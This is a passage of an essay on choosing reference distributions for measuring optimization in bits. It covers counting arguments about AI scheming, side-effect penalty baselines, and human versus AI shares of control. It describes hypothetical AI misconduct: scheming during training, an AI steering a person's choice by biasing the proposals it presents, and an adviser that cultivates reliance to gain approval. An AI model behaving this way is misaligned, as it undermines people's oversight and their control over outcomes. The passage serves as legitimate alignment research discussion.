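*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of such reasoning. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, considered a version about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, but only fairly specific goals make an AI behave well without scheming, so there are "more" possible schemers and we should expect training to produce one.

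In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 conceivable answers, so an astronomical number of functions get all 992 right, and nearly all of those functions get almost all the other problems wrong. If training picked uniformly among these functions, a network that also got half of the other problems right would score about 600 million bits. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so this result can't be explained by saying that bad networks are impossible.

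Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument for scheming because it applies the principle of indifference to goals. That principle gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them, so its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox about random chords.

Carlsmith finds a looser version of the counting argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a specific reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves serious weight. Belrose and Pope reply that the same could be said of memorizing the training data. One response is that researchers spent years finding methods that prevent memorization, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Other critics would weight programs by simplicity instead of counting functions equally.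 A short program can add any two numbers, so under this weighting, networks should learn to add, and the parallel argument about memorization fails. The weighting might still favor schemers, because their goals can be very simple. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous, and that training adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network instead of searching through programs of different lengths.

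The addition example is strong evidence against a uniform distribution over functions. It doesn't show how often training produces schemers, because a network that only adds numbers has no opportunity to scheme.

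## How to choose the reference distribution

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that measuring optimization power requires deciding when a world with the optimizer and a world without it count as the same outcome. In his example, a system always brings about X6, one of eight states that would be equally likely if the system didn't exist. But a complete description of a world includes whether the system is in it. The X6 that the system produces is therefore a different world from the X6 that could have arisen by itself, and has zero probability without the system.

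Armstrong concluded that the measure needs some coarse-graining, which means treating worlds that differ only in irrelevant details as one outcome. In MacDermott's example of the tidying robot, "a tidy room with a robot in it" can't arise without the robot, so it scores infinitely many bits, while "a tidy room" scores 11. Someone has to decide that the robot's presence is irrelevant. Such decisions are easy when the outcome is a text, which is the same whoever wrote it. They are harder when an AI has managed a company for a year, because the company also has different staff, suppliers and habits. Whether an owner can ignore these differences depends on whether they care only about profit or also about the staff.

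### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, raised a related objection using Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but is almost certain that they will arrive, so arriving scores close to zero bits under the visitor's actual beliefs. It scores many bits only if the friend in the reference distribution turns at random at every intersection. To construct that distribution, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping all other beliefs, such as those about the roads. Demski argues that this requires already having a way to pick out the agent, so the measure can be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

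For an AI's search, the objection is often easy to answer because engineers know which part of the software does the searching. In best-of-n sampling, they can switch off the selection step and leave the model, prompt and temperature unchanged. But many language models now try several approaches in their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can't switch off this search separately from the rest of the model. They could forbid the reasoning or limit its length, but these two options would give different reference distributions.

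Under Demski's own proposal, an observer regards a system as pursuing a goal if the observer, after learning the system's choice, would make the same choice when pursuing that goal. This test uses the observer's actual beliefs and does not require deleting the agent, but it gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. It also has trouble with weak agents, because a strong chess player would not copy a beginner's moves even though the beginner is trying to win. Demski suggests judging such agents from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge or computing time, but that observer is again a reference that must be chosen.

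### What happens to the bits when everything is known

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that understanding a process better should not make its results less optimized. Programmers who write a search algorithm may know exactly where it will end up, yet it is still a search algorithm. Alex Altair, who also studies optimization, replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, and that using it doesn't require believing that none is. Baker answered that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer", and compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair then distinguished a measure from a definition. An object has a length, but "a thing that has length" doesn't define an object. Similarly, optimization means that a system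 moves up an ordering of states, and the bits measure how far it moves.

Altair's reply is right about knowledge of the optimizer, since learning how the robot works doesn't change the chance that the room would be tidy without it. But if the world without the robot is deterministic, complete knowledge of that world makes the chance either 0 or 1, so the robot scores infinitely many bits or none. A score between these extremes requires a reference distribution with some uncertainty left in it. A language model's sampler provides this uncertainty, as long as the reference distribution isn't conditioned on the particular random numbers the computer used.

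The critic who called finding the default distribution "the entire problem" imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores far more bits if the reference is a world where nobody presses either. If the reference is someone who presses one of the buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The first reference measures how unusual the result is and the second measures what the choice of button contributed, which suggests that these are separate problems, each with its own default.

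### Four tests

A candidate reference distribution should leave out the process under study while keeping everything else. It should give the target region the same probability when someone describes the same outcomes in another way, for instance in a different alphabet or on a different scale. People should be able to sample from it or estimate the probability by other means. Lastly, it should answer the question that the person asked. The four main candidates do as follows:

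| Reference distribution | Leaves out the search | Survives a new description | Allows an estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over strings | Yes | No | Rarely, because random strings almost never succeed | How rare are good answers among all strings? |
| Universal prior | No, because short programs can search | Up to a constant | Usually only an upper bound | How briefly can one specify a good answer? |
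| Model prior | Yes, but keeps the effects of training | Yes | Yes, to about 20 bits by plain sampling | What did the search add to this model? |
| Human reference distribution | Yes, if the people work without the AI | Yes | To a few bits, at high cost | What did the AI add relative to these people? |

The model prior and the human reference distribution pass the second test because they describe processes that produce answers. If one draft in eight is acceptable, converting the drafts to another file format doesn't change that fraction. The universal prior depends on the choice of machine, and Hibbard (2008) shows that the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is biased unless this choice is restricted.

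A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an example where the uniform distribution fails the fourth test. The first task is to output 10 million identical bits, and the second is to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits under the uniform distribution. The song scores fewer bits because many strings would work, even though the first task needs only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed, which is correct but applies only to blind guessing. Under the universal prior, a solution to the first task scores at most the length of a very short program.

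Even with a different reference distribution, bits don't always measure difficulty. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. If we choose instances of the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator scores as many bits for subtracting as a powerful AI does for solving the formula.

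### Which question to ask

A reference distribution for testing whether *any* optimizer was at work has to describe the world without one. Suppose someone finds a grid of suburban houses on a hill where they expected natural forest. The natural processes that produce forests are a suitable reference, and a grid of houses is extremely improbable under them. A uniform distribution over arrangements of atoms would be a poor choice, because a forest is extremely improbable under it too. The model prior and the human reference distribution are also unsuitable, because training and human skill are themselves forms of optimization.

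The best reference for measuring what a search added is the same model's prior under the prompt the person would otherwise have used. A buyer comparing the search with an equally expensive alternative should instead use plain sampling with the same budget as the reference. Setting a limit on harm requires a trusted policy as the reference.

Measuring what the AI added *for this person* requires a narrower reference than a population of experts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes how good an AI's information is from how much of it is new to the person. Less of it is new when the person and the AI rely on the same clues. Suppose a person and an AI each find a correct answer half the time, and the person can recognize correct answers. The AI adds nothing if they always fail on the same problems, but if their failures are independent, the chance of success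 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.58 bits. The paper's second factor is misuse, which can keep the person from getting the full value of the new information. The number of bits may even be negative for a person who can't recognize correct answers and replaces good ones with the AI's bad ones.

One person can't attempt the same problem repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts, so this reference is hard to sample. A practical substitute is to randomly assign similar people to work with or without the AI. If 60 of 100 succeed with it and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the AI adds about 1.6 bits for the group, though some members may gain much more and others nothing.

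### Baselines for side effects

Researchers who penalize AI agents for side effects face the same choice of default. They subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as the world departs from a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines in small simulated worlds:

| Baseline | Comparison state | Problem |
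|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent may go unpenalized for harm that inaction would also cause |

In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three types of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the state after the diner eats it is far from the starting state. Under the other two baselines, the agent left the sushi alone.

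In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, several penalties led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline prevented this. But Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would crash the car, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better default.

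Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind could knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door and doesn't reduce the penalty when it closes the door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. The inaction baseline provides that incentive, but it also rewards putting the first vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that permits desirable undoing and prevents the undesirable kind.

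The starting point of the comparison also affects the number of bits. Suppose a programmer working alone has a 1 in 4 chance of completing a program. An AI helps with the first nine of ten steps but makes the code so hard to follow that the programmer would now have only a 1 in 64 chance of finishing it alone. If the AI then completes the program, its last step is worth 6 bits compared with the programmer taking over at that point, but its whole contribution is worth only 2 bits compared with the programmer working alone from the beginning. The first nine steps lowered the programmer's chance by 4 bits, so counting only the last step credits the AI for overcoming a difficulty it caused.

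### From bits to control

The choice of reference has larger consequences when people use bits to argue about who is in control. The argument goes as follows:

1. The AI's output is improbable by B bits.
2. A person who chooses among k proposals adds at most log₂ k bits.
3. Shares of the bits are shares of the steering.
4. If B is much larger than log₂ k, the AI therefore does most of the steering.

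The reference distribution determines B in the first premise. In the earlier example with eight proposals, changing the reference moved the AI's figure from 297 bits to less than zero, while the person's stayed at 2.39. Anyone defending the argument has to name a reference and explain why it is the right one for measuring control. The uniform distribution is a poor choice because nobody would have used random strings without the AI.

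The second premise is correct for a single choice but leaves out much of what people do. If each choice becomes the starting point for the next eight proposals, ten rounds allow up to 30 bits. People also write the prompt, decide what counts as a good answer and stop the work if they don't like where it is going. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model for research and engineering, examined 769 task records from 56 people who helped develop the model. AI agents frequently proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The participants rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI. If the reference is the same people working alone, the AI would be credited with many bits for those tasks, even though people kept most of the final say. The ratings don't give a reliable number of bits, because they are guesses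 and nobody attempted the work without AI.

### Are shares of bits shares of steering?

The case for the third premise is strongest when the reference distribution describes how the AI would act without the person's input. Suppose a passenger names one of 1,024 destinations and a taxi driver then makes 100 turns, each a choice among three roads. If the reference is random turns, the exact route has a surprisal of 158 bits. The destination accounts for 10 of these, so the passenger's share is 6 percent, even though the driver only followed instructions. If the reference is the same driver given a random destination, and each destination has one route, the route has a surprisal of 10 bits and the passenger's share is 100 percent. The second result matches the ordinary judgment that the passenger decided where to go.

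Xie and colleagues propose a ratio that uses this second kind of reference, and they suggest that authors could use the ratio to document the originality of AI-assisted work. It largely agreed with human annotators, but the annotators judged contributions of information, which could differ from control.

Another measure that supports the premise comes from research on automation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share of causal responsibility as

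H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

where Z is the result, H(Z) is its entropy, and the numerator is the entropy that remains once one knows what the automation did. If the final text has an entropy of 300 bits and 3 bits remain once the AI has presented its eight proposals, the human share is 1 percent. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to an operator who responds to an alert about a milk container. The operator's share is 1 only if the operator's action is independent of the alert, and it is 0 only if the alert completely determines the action.

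Choosing the proposals can also give an AI real control. Suppose each acceptable design uses parts from one of 16 suppliers, each supplier accounts for the same number of designs, and the supplier doesn't affect quality. With an unbiased search, the person would end up with supplier A's parts 1 time in 16. An AI that favors supplier A could present eight designs that all use supplier A's parts. The person's choice among the eight, which is worth 3 bits, then has no effect on which supplier is used, and the AI has steered that part of the result by 4 bits.

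The same example shows why the third premise needs more support. The AI's 4 bits of steering toward supplier A would be the same whether finding an acceptable design took 10 bits or 300, because those other bits went into meeting the person's own requirements. An unbiased AI might score as many bits for finding a good design without steering the choice of supplier. Likewise, a calculator that returns a 100-digit product scores 332 bits under a uniform distribution over 100-digit strings, but the person who entered the numbers determined the answer.

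Even people who agree on the reference can disagree about the third premise, because entropy also counts random variation. Suppose an AI recommends each of eight options equally often, and a person follows the recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The ResQu formula gives this person a share of 25 percent, because 0.75 of the 3 bits of entropy in their choices remain when the recommendation is known. A person who checks every recommendation and accepts them all because each is correct gets a share of zero. The second person exercises more control, because they would have rejected a bad recommendation.

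Some bits can't be credited to the person or the AI alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) divides the information that a person and an AI provide about a result into four parts: unique to the person, unique to the AI, available from either, and available only from both together. If an AI's question makes a person remember something useful, the paper assigns that knowledge to the last part. Splitting that part between the person and the AI requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

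Bits also don't measure how much the result matters. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI that wants a coin not to land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin and surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure the coin is gone. Its optimization power is at most about 1 bit, because a fair coin would have landed tails half the time anyway. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the opposite case, in which an AI's solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than a human one but only slightly better. Someone reasoning from shares of bits would worry far more about the second AI than the first.

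### Measuring influence directly

A more direct test of control is to change the AI's goal while keeping the person and the task the same, and see how much the result changes. In the supplier example, this means using an AI that favors supplier B. If the person then ends up with supplier B instead of A, the AI controlled the choice of supplier. Using a person with different preferences tests the person's control in the same way. Both can have a large influence, so the two influences need not add up to 100 percent.

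In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck" and to be zero if the adviser's messages have no effect. The adviser's power is the greatest change it can make to the course of events, compared with what the person would have done without the advice. The person's power is what they can still secure whatever the adviser says, so a veto counts even if the person never uses it. In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At ε = 0.01, no message can change the probability of any event at the next step by more than 1 percentage point, however many bits of search went into choosing it.

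The adviser can raise ε over time by encouraging the person to rely on it. A message can encourage reliance even if it recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking how far each piece of advice departs from the person's default would miss this effect. In Oberman's example, an adviser rewarded for approval in each round does best by just answering in a 15-round session, but by building reliance first in a 16-round one. The model doesn't cover people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. Its baseline is also always the person's original unaided self, although people may lose skills they stop using.

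Control can still be measured in bits, based on the goals a person can attain rather than the improbability of the AI's answer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) combines a person's ability to attain each goal they might have and takes a base-2 logarithm. In a simple version that adds up the chances of success, a person who can reliably attain any of eight goals has 3 bits of power. The person loses 2 bits if relying on an AI leaves only two of those goals attainable, and loses none if all eight remain attainable, even when the AI's latest answer scored 300 bits under the uniform distribution.
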